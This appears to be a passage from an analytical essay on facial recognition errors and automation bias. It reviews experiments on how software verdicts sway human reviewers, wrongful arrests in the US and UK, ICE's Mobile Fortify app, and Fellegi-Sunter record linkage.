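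The test with easy pairs comes closest to checking the usual argument for human review, which is that a person will notice an obvious mistake. In this test, the computer was wrong only about pairs that at least 89% of people had judged correctly without help. Carragher and Hancock expected participants to catch these mistakes and beat the computer. The participants did no better than the group whose computer was wrong about the hardest pairs, and their accuracy on the easy pairs fell when the computer's wrong answer appeared beside them. Wrong answers reduced accuracy more on the hard pairs, presumably because people were less sure of their own answers.

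In the first experiment, a wrong "same" verdict lowered accuracy on pairs of strangers by 15 percentage points, and a wrong "different" verdict lowered it on same-person pairs by 5. There were only two pairs of each kind, so these figures are rough.

Carragher and Hancock found that a computer that was wrong almost half the time did not make people's judgements less accurate, even when they did not know how often it was wrong. They find this somewhat reassuring and suggest that people can sense a system's accuracy. A simpler explanation is that the effects of its right and wrong answers nearly cancelled out. If a right answer raises the chance of a correct judgement by ten percentage points and a wrong one lowers it by ten, a computer that is right 54.8% of the time will improve accuracy by only about one point, too little for the experiment to detect. In the Maryland experiment, random labels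 also pulled people's judgements both ways but left overall accuracy almost unchanged.

Reviewers' overall accuracy can hide automation bias even when the machine is usually right. Suppose reviewers respond to labels as the Maryland volunteers did, but the labels are right 97.6% of the time. They would mistake 17% of all pairs of different people for the same person, slightly fewer than without labels. But among the pairs that the machine had wrongly labelled as the same person, they would accept 25%, and these are the only false matches a reviewer is there to catch.

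### Rare impostors and repeated "match" verdicts

These experiments used equal numbers of same-person and different-person pairs. At a border, nearly everyone carries their own passport, and people who rarely meet an impostor become worse at spotting one. *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2014 experiment by Papesh and Goldinger in which participants missed almost half the different-person pairs when these made up 10% of the test, compared with a quarter when they made up 50%.

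Mueller and colleagues tested Londoners online with 160 pairs of men's faces, only 16 of which showed different people. Participants rated each pair without help, then immediately rated it again with the output of a real face recognition system. The system made no mistakes on these faces, and participants knew that it had been over 99.9% accurate in similar tests. One group of 54 saw a similarity score from 0 to 1, with a threshold of 0.5. Another group of 56 saw only "match" or "mismatch".

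Both groups improved by about the same amount. Nobody reached 100%, although they could have done so by copying the system every time. Participants who saw only the verdict had a lower threshold for answering "match", so they wrongly accepted more pairs of different people. Their threshold was lower even in the ratings they gave before the verdict appeared, and most of the change came early in the test. A long run of "match" verdicts had apparently changed how they judged the next pair.

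The score also helped people judge when to rely on the system. Participants who saw it changed their confidence only a little when the score was close to the threshold and a lot when it was far away. Those who saw only the verdict changed their confidence by about the same amount for every pair, even when the system was closest to being wrong.

A further 111 people took the test with no machine, and their criterion did not differ significantly from that of the verdict group, so the bare verdict may not have caused all of the lean towards "match". The shortage of impostors may have been enough to produce the lean, and the score may have partly prevented it. Because the system made no mistakes, the experiment also could not measure how often people notice the system's mistakes.

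Participants' general trust in AI, measured with ten questions after the test, was not clearly related to how well they did with the system's help or how much they gained from it. Trust in a particular system may matter more, but someone who trusts an accurate system will follow more of its correct verdicts and probably more of its false ones too. People who were better at the task alone also made better use of the help. Mueller and colleagues mention later research in which some participants were perfectly accurate with a machine's help, so a poor average does not rule out finding reviewers who work well with the software.

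### Scores and list order

US police systems typically list candidates in rank order, according to a defence expert's affidavit published by NACDL (2019), an association of American criminal defence lawyers. Depending on the agency's settings, the list may also show a score, which may be a percentage or a whole number on a scale the reviewer does not know. New York's police received lists of 200 or more candidates.

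In Carragher and Hancock's test, adding a similarity value to the verdict made no significant difference to accuracy. The researchers made up the values but kept the network's ranking of the pairs, so a value close to the threshold could warn participants of a doubtful answer. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) assigned the scores at random. They showed 149 American adults a surveillance image of a robber and three candidates, all presumably innocent men found through a reverse image search. The candidates' faces appeared in random order, but the first always had a "biometric confidence score" of 98, the second 90 and the third 84.

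| Score | Average similarity rating, out of 7 | Share of identifications |
|---|---|---|
| 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |

The same face looked more like the robber to participants when it had a higher score. But the score did not affect whom they picked, so the paper's claim that automation bias impeded the identifications is too strong. All three scores were high, and participants may have read each as an endorsement. Almost three-quarters picked one of the three innocent men, but nobody did the task without scores, so we don't know whether the scores contributed.

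The order of search results has affected professional examiners' decisions. In 2012, Dror and colleagues ran real searches of a fingerprint database and shuffled the results before giving them to examiners. According to Stewart and Kukucka, the examiners spent more time on the top print and more often declared it a match, whether or not it was one. They presumably spent less time on true matches further down, so this could cause missed matches as well as false ones.

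The length of the list may explain why order mattered to the fingerprint examiners but not to the volunteers. Reviewers don't need a ranking to decide where to look among three faces on one page, but they can hardly give equal attention to 50 or 200 candidates, and the ranking is an easy way to divide it. Longer lists also cause more errors in themselves. In a 2018 study by Heyer and colleagues, cited by Carragher and Hancock, both novices and professional facial reviewers made more mistakes as the number of candidates grew.

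### A criminal record beside the photograph

Some systems also show the reviewer what the police know about a candidate. In a second task, Stewart and Kukucka replaced the scores with biographies assigned at random. One candidate had convictions for similar crimes, one had been in prison when the robbery took place and one had served in the US Coast Guard. Of the 84 people who picked somebody, 51% picked the man with the convictions, 26% the man who had been in prison at the time and 23% the man who had served in the Coast Guard.

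A record of similar crimes may be a reason to investigate someone, but it has no bearing on whether two photographs show the same face. In the terms of the earlier bus example, it can change the prior odds but not the likelihood ratio. If a reviewer lets the record affect the comparison, the investigator may then cite the same record as support for the match, with no way to tell that it has been counted twice.

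Twenty-two people chose the man who had been in prison during the robbery and so could not have committed it. Stewart and Kukucka suspect that inattentive participants noticed the prison sentence but not its dates. That is plausible, since only 14% of participants made fewer than two mistakes on a six-item memory check. The convictions may have affected choices more than the scores did because a story is more persuasive than a number, but the experiment cannot separate that explanation from the effect of using different faces in the two tasks. The men in the task with scores were white, those in the task with biographies were Black, and most participants were white.

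Knowing a colleague's opinion can affect a decision in a similar way. Curley, Breese and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, showed 195 people short CCTV-style videos, then a face that might or might not belong to the person in the video. Before some of the faces, participants read that someone with exceptional face recognition ability had judged it a match or not a match. When the face was the right one, reading "match" made people more accurate, more confident and faster. They may have been faster because they looked less carefully or just because they had less doubt.

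Being good at recognising faces did not protect people from this influence. But only one of the 195 participants scored as high as a typical super-recogniser, so we can learn little from the experiment about the people police forces select for this ability. The experiment also tested memory for a face, whereas a police reviewer can see both images on screen.

### Whether a human check makes a match safe

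The software's errors and the reviewer's are related, and seeing the software's choice makes the reviewer more likely to accept it. This weakens the argument for human review, which is that both would have to be wrong before an innocent person came under suspicion. For same-person pairs, Carragher and Hancock found a correlation of 0.56 between the network's similarity score and the share of people who judged the pair correctly, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. For pairs of strangers, the correlation was weaker (−0.27), and people tended to do worse on pairs that the network scored as more alike.

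Review still removes many false matches. If reviewers behaved like the Maryland volunteers after a "same" label, they would accept 72% of correct matches and 25% of false ones. The table applies these rates to 1,000 matches returned by the software, with different shares of correct matches.

| Right names | Wrong names | Wrong names after review | Right names lost in review | Share of accepted names that are wrong |
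|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 100 | 25 | 252 | 4% |
| 500 | 500 | 125 | 140 | 26% |
| 100 | 900 | 225 | 28 | 76% |

In every row, the reviewers reject three-quarters of the wrong names. The chance that an accepted name is right depends mostly on what the software sends them. In the bottom row, three out of four accepted names are still wrong. Police reviewers who reject candidates all day would probably become stricter than these volunteers, so a smaller share of the names they accept would be wrong. But an investigator who knows only that a colleague approved the match cannot tell which row applies.

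### Whether an accurate machine does better alone

The same experiments support an argument against human review. In the first test by Carragher and Hancock, the computer alone made two mistakes in 84 pairs, and people using its help made about 14. On this evidence, an organisation that wanted the fewest errors should stop people from overruling the machine.

That conclusion depends on counting every error equally. When a reviewer checks the names from a search, the reviewer can only remove names, so review can reduce false matches and can never reduce missed ones. In the top row of the table, it prevents 75 false matches and loses 252 true ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much worse a false match is. If H and F are the shares of right and wrong names that reviewers accept, review does more good than harm when:

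cost of a false match / cost of a missed match > [(1 − H) × right names] / [(1 − F) × wrong names]

For the top row, the right-hand side is 252 / 75, or about 3.4, so review is worthwhile only if wrongly naming someone is more than 3.4 times as bad as losing a true match. The figure is about 0.4 for the middle row and 0.04 for the bottom row, so review is worthwhile there even if wrongly naming someone is much less serious than losing a true match.

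Police searches without a threshold are like the bottom row or worse, because most candidates on a full list must be strangers. Leaving the decision to the software would mean treating the top-ranked face as the suspect even when the right person is not in the gallery. A false match can also put an innocent person in custody, whereas police who miss a match can usually investigate in other ways. These are strong reasons to keep a human reviewer, even though the reviewer is unreliable.

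A passport gate is closer to the top row, because nearly every traveller is the person in the passport. If officers second-guessed every match, they would mostly delay honest people. But Mueller and colleagues call a missed impostor a particularly serious mistake in national security, so catching even a rare one might justify many delays. Unlike a reviewer checking search results, an officer at a gate can also add a false match by overruling a "different people" verdict and letting an impostor through.

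The software's advantage over people may also be larger in these experiments than in police work. The photographs were fairly good, and the real networks got every pair right. The software would be less accurate with a blurred CCTV still, and people can sometimes notice details it doesn't take into account, such as an age that rules out a match.

### From volunteers to police staff

Nearly all these results come from members of the public who earned a few pounds or dollars and risked nothing by being wrong. Police staff have more reason to take care, and specialist examiners are more cautious about declaring a match. Both differences should reduce wrong acceptances.

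However, staff who use a system every day may follow it more readily than volunteers who are new to it. Carragher and Hancock note that experience with an accurate machine can build trust and lead people to rely on it more. Many official users also lack training. Stewart and Kukucka cite a 2023 report by the US Government Accountability Office, which found that only 5% of FBI agents who used facial recognition had completed formal training in it. Untrained staff at seven US agencies had run almost 60,000 searches.

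Expertise does not seem to remove bias. The fingerprint examiners misled by list order were professionals. In a smaller study from 2006, also cited by Stewart and Kukucka, fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgements about the same prints after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. In a 2019 experiment, irrelevant information influenced experienced crime scene investigators as much as it did students.

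A machine's verdict therefore probably sways police reviewers in the same direction, but the size of the effect may differ. The rise from 19% to 25% was measured with one set of faces and one kind of label. In the 2006 study, outside information influenced examiners more when the prints were difficult, so a machine's verdict may influence reviewers most when they are judging the dark, blurred stills that police often have.

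## How a false match becomes an arrest

After a reviewer accepts a look-alike, the investigator who receives the name can still catch the mistake, for example by checking where that person was at the time of the crime. Police rules in Britain and the United States call for independent evidence of this kind. In the known wrongful arrests, officers skipped the check or relied on another comparison of faces.

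### How the warning gets lost

A reviewer who has worked through a candidate list knows how many other people were on it and how blurred the probe image was. The investigator may receive only a name and a photograph, and may pass the name on with even less explanation.

This happened to Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma. According to Yu and Wessler, a woman impersonated account holders at bank branches in three Maryland counties in December 2019 and January 2020. A bank investigator emailed the woman's picture to a mailing list for police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran a face search and sent back Williams's name. The bank investigator told police in the first county that the name came from facial recognition software, but not who had run the search or how. Police in the other two counties heard only that someone had "recognized" the woman as Williams, a suspect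 in the first county's case.

Another force's suspicions therefore seemed to support those of the second and third police forces, but all three were relying on one search by an unknown person. Detectives compared the photographs and thought the women looked alike. They didn't check whether Williams had been in Maryland, although the location tags on her social media posts suggested she was in Oklahoma. She was arrested in June 2021 and spent six months in jail. Yu and Wessler, whose organisation represents her, also accuse the police of hiding the face search from the court that issued the warrant.

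### Why a line-up does not corroborate a match

American police often follow a match with a photo line-up. They show a witness the suspect's photograph among several "fillers", photographs of people known to be innocent. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed in Robert Dillon's lawsuit in Florida, counts 15 known US wrongful arrests after false face matches. In more than half of them, a witness picked the look-alike from a line-up.

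A fair line-up should give an innocent suspect no more chance of being picked than any filler. This is plausible if police found the suspect through evidence unrelated to his face, such as a payment record. But a face search selects someone because he looks like the person in the footage. Police then choose fillers who resemble the suspect, so the fillers resemble the offender only indirectly. Even an innocent suspect will therefore usually look more like the offender than anyone else in the line-up does.

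The likelihood ratio shows how much this weakens the evidence. Suppose witnesses pick the offender from 60% of line-ups that include him, and pick somebody from 60% of line-ups that don't. If an innocent suspect and five fillers are equally likely to be picked, witnesses pick the suspect 10% of the time. A witness is then six times as likely to pick the suspect if he is guilty as if he is innocent, so the likelihood ratio is 6. If the innocent suspect is a look-alike who attracts two-thirds of the mistaken picks, witnesses pick him 40% of the time and the ratio falls to 1.5.

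Suppose there was about a 9% chance (odds of 1 to 10) before the line-up that the police had the right man. The witness's choice would raise this to 38% in the ordinary line-up but only to 13% in the one built from a face search, even though the witness may be equally certain in both.

Gary Wells, a psychologist who studies mistaken eyewitnesses, told The Washington Post for *Arrested by AI* (2025) that police may effectively "trick" a witness in this way, knowingly or not. No experiment seems to have measured how often witnesses pick innocent suspects from line-ups built from face searches. The nearest evidence is Stewart and Kukucka's robbery experiment, in which most participants picked a presumably innocent man. However, they had a picture of the robber in front of them, while a witness has to rely on memory.

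A line-up after a face search can still be useful. A witness may remember something the camera missed. A witness who rejects the suspect also gives the police good reason to doubt the match, but this helps only if officers are willing to accept the rejection.

In St. Louis, police ran a face recognition search on a still of an attacker whose face was partly hidden by a hood and a surgical mask, and chose Christopher Gatlin from the results. The victim had a brain injury and said he remembered very little. According to The Washington Post, he put Gatlin's photograph in the discard pile and pointed to another man. A detective then encouraged him to imagine both men in a stocking cap, and he switched to Gatlin.

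The victim's identification of Gatlin was the only evidence when police filed their complaint. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he had cut off an ankle monitor while on release. A judge later barred the identification from court, and prosecutors dropped the charges. The lead detective agreed in court that the method used to identify him was not reliable. St. Louis County police said they train officers to find independent evidence and require supervisors to review such cases.

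A warrant application can make the problem worse by listing the match and the witness's choice as separate evidence. The judge then sees two identifications of the same man and, unless the application explains why he was in the line-up, cannot tell that the second depended on the first.

### Robert Williams

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams over the theft of watches from a shop. A trained image examiner working for the state of Michigan had picked him from hundreds of photographs that face-matching software returned. The Washington Post quotes her explanation from a 2023 deposition: "I loved his facial hair growth pattern". She also mentioned his lips, his cheeks and the whites of his eyes.

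These similarities may have been real, like some of those in the Mayfield case, so her explanation is weaker evidence than it sounds.

The Michigan State Police declined to comment on the error but said it relies on investigators to corroborate its leads. Detroit police followed the match with a photo line-up. They had no independent evidence connecting Williams to the theft, and checking where he was at the time was an obvious step before seeking a warrant. Williams spent about 30 hours in custody. Detroit later paid him $300,000 and agreed to require independent evidence before officers seek a warrant in such cases.

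### Robert Dillon

Dillon's complaint gives the most detailed public account of a wrongful arrest. It quotes police records but also contains allegations that no court has yet tested.

In November 2023, a man tried to persuade a girl under 12 to leave a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach with him. An officer used his phone to photograph the surveillance footage on the restaurant's computer screen. The suspect's face was partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. The ACLU believes police used these photographs for the face recognition search, although they could have obtained better images from the video file.

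A sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office, a separate agency, submitted the pictures for a face search and emailed the result to the investigator in Jacksonville Beach. The investigator's notes record "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon. The ACLU alleges that the email did not include a warning that the result was only a lead, the number of other candidates or their scores, and it found no sign that the investigator asked for this information.

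Dillon lived in Fort Myers, more than 300 miles away. The investigator phoned him the same day. Dillon says he denied any involvement, told the investigator he had never been to Jacksonville Beach, and described a scar running from his hairline to his nose. Nearly four weeks later, another officer showed six photographs to the restaurant's manager, who wrote that she was "100%" sure about Dillon.

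The ACLU objects that the manager had not witnessed the crime. That matters less than it seems, because the footage showed what the suspect did and police mainly needed to know who he was. She had also seen the suspect several times before, which should have made her a better witness than someone who had seen him once. But two months had passed, and police had put a man in the line-up because software found that he looked like the suspect.

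She said the suspect was a regular customer, which should have counted for more than her choice because it hardly fits Dillon, who lived over 300 miles away. The investigator knew both facts, but according to the ACLU he left them out of the warrant application, along with Dillon's denial and the poor quality of the images. He also left out a search of licence plate readers, which had found neither of Dillon's vehicles in the county around the time of the incident. The search is weaker evidence of innocence, since plate readers do not cover every road and Dillon could have travelled in another vehicle.

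The police could have asked the restaurant for other evidence of the suspect's identity. He had apparently ordered online or through an app, so the restaurant might have had his payment or account details, as well as clearer footage from his earlier visits. The ACLU alleges that the investigator sought neither, and that no supervisor reviewed the warrant application.

According to the warrant application, the manager had picked "the same subject identified by Sergeant Walters using facial recognition technology". The judge signed the warrant on 1 August 2024. The deputy who arrested Dillon on 26 August told him, "This isn't our investigation, it's all Jacksonville." Dillon spent the night in jail. Prosecutors dropped the charges on 24 October, 59 days after his arrest. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* cites a local report that Dillon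 had sent prosecutors text messages showing he had a normal working day on the date of the crime.

Each agency has placed the responsibility on someone else. Jacksonville Beach police said that the State Attorney's Office alone decides whether to go ahead with a warrant. The Jacksonville sheriff said he "would probably kick" an officer out of his office for offering a face match as probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest. The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs Florida's shared system, said the officer was wrong to find probable cause based "solely" on a face search. The ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) originally named the Pinellas sheriff as a defendant, but the amended version does not.

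Jacksonville Beach's policy told officers not to act solely on a search result, but it did not explain what other evidence they needed. The word "solely" leaves a gap, because the investigator nominally had a witness as well. As the ACLU points out, an officer could reasonably have thought that a line-up satisfied the policy.

### Angela Lipps

In April and May 2025, a woman used fake identification to withdraw money from banks in and around Fargo, North Dakota. Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million* reports that police in neighbouring West Fargo ran the photograph from a fake ID through Clearview AI, a commercial facial recognition service. It returned a social media photograph of Angela Lipps, who lived about 1,200 miles away in Tennessee.

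Police in West Fargo and Fargo now had the same lead. West Fargo police did not seek charges against Lipps because, she alleges, nothing corroborated the match. Fargo police obtained a warrant for her arrest. Her public defender told KFGO, a local broadcaster, that Fargo police had checked her Facebook page to see whether she looked like the woman in the surveillance video, "and then it kind of ended at that".

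The Fargo detectives had also misunderstood which photographs the software had compared. Dave Zibolski, then the police chief, said they "assumed wrongly" that West Fargo had submitted surveillance photographs along with the one from the fake ID, according to FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother sues Fargo after being held in jail for 6 months*. Zibolski noted that the person using a fake ID is not necessarily the person in its photograph. Even a correct match would therefore have identified only the woman in that photograph. The public accounts do not establish who she was.

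Lipps's bank records indicate she was in Tennessee at the time of the thefts. Her lawyer produced them after her extradition, but the Fargo detective could have sought them before he asked for a warrant. Lipps also alleges that he ignored visible differences, including a tattoo on her neck that the woman in the footage did not have.

Reports differ on how long Lipps spent in jail. Her lawyers write in the complaint, quoted in Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, that she spent "the next six months in jail". Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother in jail for months?* says she was arrested on 14 July 2025 and prosecutors dismissed the charges on 24 December, 163 days later, or a little over five months. Lipps says she spent 108 of those days in a Tennessee jail, which Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To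 Apologize To Tennessee Grandma Jailed* (2026) rounds up to almost four months. Gulf News reports that part of her detention in Tennessee also involved probation violations for earlier, unrelated conduct, so the false accusation may not account for all of it.

*Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest* (Ratanpal, 2026) reports that Fargo police first denied any wrongdoing but admitted errors in March 2026. Zibolski apologised to the community but not to Lipps, because the investigation was still open. The department said it would stop using information from West Fargo's system and increase oversight. Lipps is seeking $10 million from the city and the detective. The city has declined to comment on the lawsuit, and no court has ruled on her claims.

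### Alvi Choudhury

Hampshire police officers arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, while he was working at home in Southampton. Doughty Street Chambers' *Automated facial recognition software* dates the arrest to 8 January 2026. The officers were acting for Thames Valley Police, who suspected him of a £3,000 burglary in Milton Keynes, about 100 miles away. A face search had matched CCTV footage of the burglar with a custody photograph of Choudhury. Police had taken the photograph in 2021 after an earlier arrest, which he says was also a mistake, and had released him without charge.

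Choudhury offered evidence of work meetings in Southampton on the day of the burglary but spent almost ten hours in custody. In *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*, Wilding and Booth report that he described the man in the footage as about 18, with lighter skin and a bigger nose than his, and no beard. Choudhury says the officers who came to interview him told him they knew from the pictures that he was not the suspect.

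Thames Valley Police apologised for the distress but denied that the arrest was unlawful or involved racial profiling. The force said the arrest was based on the officers' "own visual assessment" after the match. It also told Choudhury that the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology". Both statements could be true, since a biased system may return a look-alike and officers may then agree with the match.

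The visual assessment relied on the same resemblance as the match, so it did not corroborate the match. The mistake may have been easier to make because his photograph was old. He was about 21 in 2021, so the picture may have looked more like an 18-year-old than he did when police arrested him.

Gould's *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested* lists warning signs that police ignored, including the photograph's age, the distance and Choudhury's lack of convictions. The distance and lack of convictions could not clear him, because a burglar may travel or have no record, but they were reasons to look further. Thames Valley's investigators could have asked about his work meetings before requesting the arrest. The officers at his door could have compared his face with the CCTV image, if they had it.

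A face match score also does not account for the rest of the body, including height and weight. Police in New York arrested Trevis Williams in April 2025, although he was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect, according to Yu and Wessler. An officer with a description of the suspect's build could have noticed these differences.

### When the match is right

In May 2025, a man on a dating app sent sexual messages, along with photographs of somebody else, to an undercover officer in Florida who was posing as a 13-year-old girl. Police used facial recognition to identify the man in the photographs, a supermarket assistant manager in Jacksonville, and arrested him. The Florida Trib's *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* found that the sender had taken the photographs from the internet to impersonate him.

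The software had found the right face, but the police wrongly assumed that the man in the photographs had sent them. The pictures did not match the account's profile photograph, which was one reason to doubt that assumption. The Florida Trib found no evidence that investigators had sought the account's data before the arrest. That data could have led them to the sender, who had pleaded guilty to the same offence a few years earlier. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office did not respond to detailed questions.

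Police in Miami made a similar mistake in 2024, when they arrested Jason Vernau over a fraudulent cheque for $36,000. A bank investigator had sent them the wrong surveillance clip. The man in it was Vernau, but he was cashing a legitimate cheque for $1,500 at the same bank on the same day. A more accurate algorithm would not have helped either man. Vernau spent three days in custody. According to his lawyer, police never checked the time of the transaction or his bank accounts.

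### How many wrongful arrests there are

When Yu and Wessler published their list in April 2026, Kimberlee Williams was the fourteenth person in the United States known to have been wrongfully arrested after a false face match. In its July complaint, the ACLU counted 15 people. The person added appears to be Jalil Richardson, who spent nearly three months in jail after the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office relied on a false match in a car theft case. Dillon, whom Biometric Update called the fifteenth, was already on the April list. By late September, Clare Garvie of the Policing Project at New York University put the total at at least 16, according to Attack of the Fanboy.

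The lists do not all count the same thing. The Washington Post counted eight people in January 2025, including Vernau, whom the ACLU's April list leaves out. The growth in the totals is also weak evidence of whether wrongful arrests are becoming more common, because cases can take years to become public. Kimberlee Williams's case took almost five years, and police had already arrested at least four of the people the ACLU later added by the time the Post published its count.

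Nobody knows how many arrests false matches have caused, because most US police departments do not have to report their use of facial recognition and few keep records of it. Only seven states explicitly require police or prosecutors to disclose it. The Post found reports that said only that a suspect "has been identified". People who don't know that police ran a search cannot attribute their arrest to it, even after prosecutors drop the case.

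Around the end of 2025, South Wales Police paid damages to a Black man whom it had wrongly arrested after he appeared 32nd on a list of possible matches. *The rise of facial recognition policing* (Wilding, 2026) reports that two solicitors were working on further claims. People who don't consult a lawyer may never learn why police suspected them.

The Post tried to find out how often American police skip corroboration. It identified 75 departments that use facial recognition, and 40 of them shared records of cases that led to arrests. Seventeen of the 40 gave too little detail to tell. Of the other 23, 15 departments in 12 states had arrested people without independent evidence connecting them to the crime.

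Of the departments with usable records, 65% had at least once arrested someone on the basis of a match without corroboration. That share may not be typical of American policing, because departments chose whether to share their files, and those with detailed records may differ from the rest. It is also a share of departments, so it does not show what proportion of arrests lacked corroboration. Some of these arrests may have been of the right person, since police can arrest a guilty person on weak evidence. Some departments denied making arrests on the basis of a match alone.

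Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested people in four cases without independent corroboration, and one of them pleaded guilty to theft. A Kentucky prosecutor defended the practice, telling the Post that officers must be able to use "common sense and available methods". But experiments on face comparison give little reason to trust an officer's common sense when the face is a look-alike chosen by software.

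### The police case for the tool

Police credit facial recognition with solving cases that would otherwise have remained unsolved. The Post cites the investigation of the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, which led to more than 1,200 convictions. Federal investigators also collected phone location data and social media posts, so the example supports using face searches to generate leads. The number of convictions does not show how many suspects the software found, or how many wrong names investigators had to rule out.

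British police offer figures mainly for live cameras. The Metropolitan Police reported a 12% fall in some crimes in part of Croydon, in south London, after it installed fixed cameras there. Wilding found that crime had risen in one of the areas where the cameras operate and in three of the six neighbouring wards. He notes that this does not disprove a benefit, but some of the crime may have moved.

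Lindsey Chiswick, who leads on facial recognition for the National Police Chiefs' Council, told the High Court that an arrest by traditional methods costs 53.9% more than one made with facial recognition. The comparison covers officers' hours but leaves out the cost of the technology. It also does not account for the type of offence, although arresting a shoplifter usually takes less work than arresting a kidnapper.

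To calculate an error rate, police would need to count all the arrests that followed a face match and establish how many involved the wrong person. The successes and the known wrongful arrests are not enough. The 16 known wrongful arrests by American police would be 1.6% of 1,000 such arrests but 0.016% of 100,000. The total number of arrests is unknown, and the real number of mistakes is probably higher than 16.

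## Matching in identity checks and official records

Border gates and benefit offices use software to check a person's claim against stored records. A traveller may claim to be the person in a passport, or a parent may claim to live in the country and qualify for a payment. A mistake in these checks usually harms an honest person whose record does not seem to fit, whereas a mistake in a police face search usually harms a stranger whom the software picked from a gallery.

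### Honest travellers who fail the check

At a passport gate, a false match lets an impostor through on someone else's passport. A missed match stops the rightful holder, who then has to prove their identity to an officer.

Even a low missed-match rate at automated border gates stops many honest people, because nearly all travellers are honest. If the gates make a million checks and miss 1% of true matches, they send about 10,000 people to manual review. If there are also 100 impostors and the gates stop them all, about 99% of the people waiting for an officer are honest.

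The Sydney passport officers rejected 6% of the right photographs and accepted 14% of the wrong ones. At those error rates, the border officers would turn away about 600 honest travellers and 86 impostors, so almost nine in ten of the people who failed both checks would be honest. Border officers can also ask questions and examine the passport, which should reduce their errors. But they see the travellers who look least like their photographs, so comparing the faces may be harder than it was in Sydney.

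The same person may also fail repeatedly. Someone who has lost a lot of weight since their passport photograph could fail at every crossing until they renew it. The 10,000 failures could therefore be 10,000 people stopped once or 1,000 people stopped ten times, and the rate would be 1% in both cases.

### Mobile Fortify

Officers of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) use a phone app called Mobile Fortify. A Department of Homeland Security (DHS) document, quoted in Raw Story's *'Frightening': DHS says people can't refuse scanning by ICE's facial recognition app*, says the app's purpose is to "verify identity". However, the Immigration Policy Tracking Project quotes an ICE email telling officers to use it on "people whose identity ICE officers do not know". Without a claimed identity to test, the app has to make a one-to-many search.

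Accounts differ on what ICE's facial recognition app searches. 404 Media's *Inside ICE’s Supercharged Facial Recognition App of 200 Million Images*, based on user manuals, describes a bank of 200 million images and access to DHS, State Department and state police databases. The officer sees the person's name, date of birth and nationality, and whether an immigration judge has ordered their deportation. According to a DHS document, the app first sends the face image to the Traveler Verification Service, a system border officers use. If that finds no match, the officer can photograph the person's fingerprints and search DHS's main biometric database.

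DHS says that the app searches only limited immigration databases and uses a high threshold, according to tportal's *Aplikacija izazvala pobunu*, a Croatian article that relays reporting by the Guardian. A high threshold doesn't show that errors are rare unless the error rate at that setting is known. If the app compared each face with 200 million images and the false match rate (FMR) were one in a billion, about 18% of searches for people not among those images would return someone else, assuming independent comparisons. Someone born in the United States who has never travelled abroad may not be among the images, in which case any name the app returns is wrong.

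There is little evidence on the app's mistakes. tportal cites a 404 Media report from January 2026 that the app gave two different wrong names for a woman officers had detained in a raid. One case among more than 100,000 uses is not enough to estimate an error rate, but the officers could see that something was wrong only because the two names differed.

A more serious claim is that officers may trust the app over identity papers. The headline of a repost of 404 Media's *You Can't Refuse To Be Scanned by ICE's Facial Recognition App* calls the app "definitive, even over birth certificate". The claim comes from Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, who said ICE officials had told him this. This is a second-hand account of ICE policy, and DHS does not appear to have published such a rule. tportal also mentions officers who disregarded papers that contradicted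 the app, but that does not prove ICE told them to.

DHS replies that the app is lawful and does not violate constitutional rights or privacy. That reply does not cover what an officer should do when a match conflicts with a birth certificate. If the officer ignores the certificate, the person loses their best chance of correcting a false match on the spot.

The DHS document also confirms that ICE does not let people decline a scan, that officers may scan citizens, and that DHS keeps the photographs for 15 years even if they match nothing. EPIC (2025), a US privacy group, objects that ICE has not assessed the privacy impact of this particular app, although the DHS document requires an assessment.

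Illinois and Chicago sued DHS in January 2026, arguing that the app exceeds the powers Congress gave it to collect biometric data. No court appears to have decided yet whether ICE may use the app. An Oregon judge issued an injunction on 27 February in a case that involved face recognition, but Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* shows that the injunction concerns warrantless arrests. ICE plans to give a similar app to local police, and more than 1,000 agencies could receive it.

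### How software links records

A face search can tell an officer who someone may be, but the officer usually acts on the record attached to the face. To build such records, public bodies have to link files that often share no reliable identity number. The standard method comes from two statisticians in Canada, Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter, who published it in 1969. It compares two records field by field and needs two figures for each field:

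- **m** is the chance that the field agrees if both records belong to the same person. It is below 1 because people move, marry and make typing mistakes.
- **u** is the chance that the field agrees if the records belong to two different people.

A field that agrees adds log2(m/u) points to the total. A field that disagrees adds log2((1 − m)/(1 − u)), which is normally negative. Log2 counts doublings, so log2(8) is 3, and each extra point doubles the strength of the evidence for a match. The values in the table are invented.

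| Field | m | u | Points if it agrees | Points if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname | 0.95 | 0.005 | 7.57 | −4.31 |
| First name | 0.90 | 0.01 | 6.49 | −3.31 |
| Date of birth | 0.97 | 0.00004 | 14.57 | −5.06 |
| Postcode | 0.80 | 0.0001 | 12.97 | −2.32 |

The software links pairs of records whose total is above an upper threshold, separates pairs below a lower one and sends the rest to staff. Suppose the thresholds are 25 and 10. Two records of a man who has moved house agree on everything but the postcode and score 26.3, so the software links them. Two records of a woman who has moved and taken her husband's surname score 14.4, so a member of staff has to decide whether they belong together.

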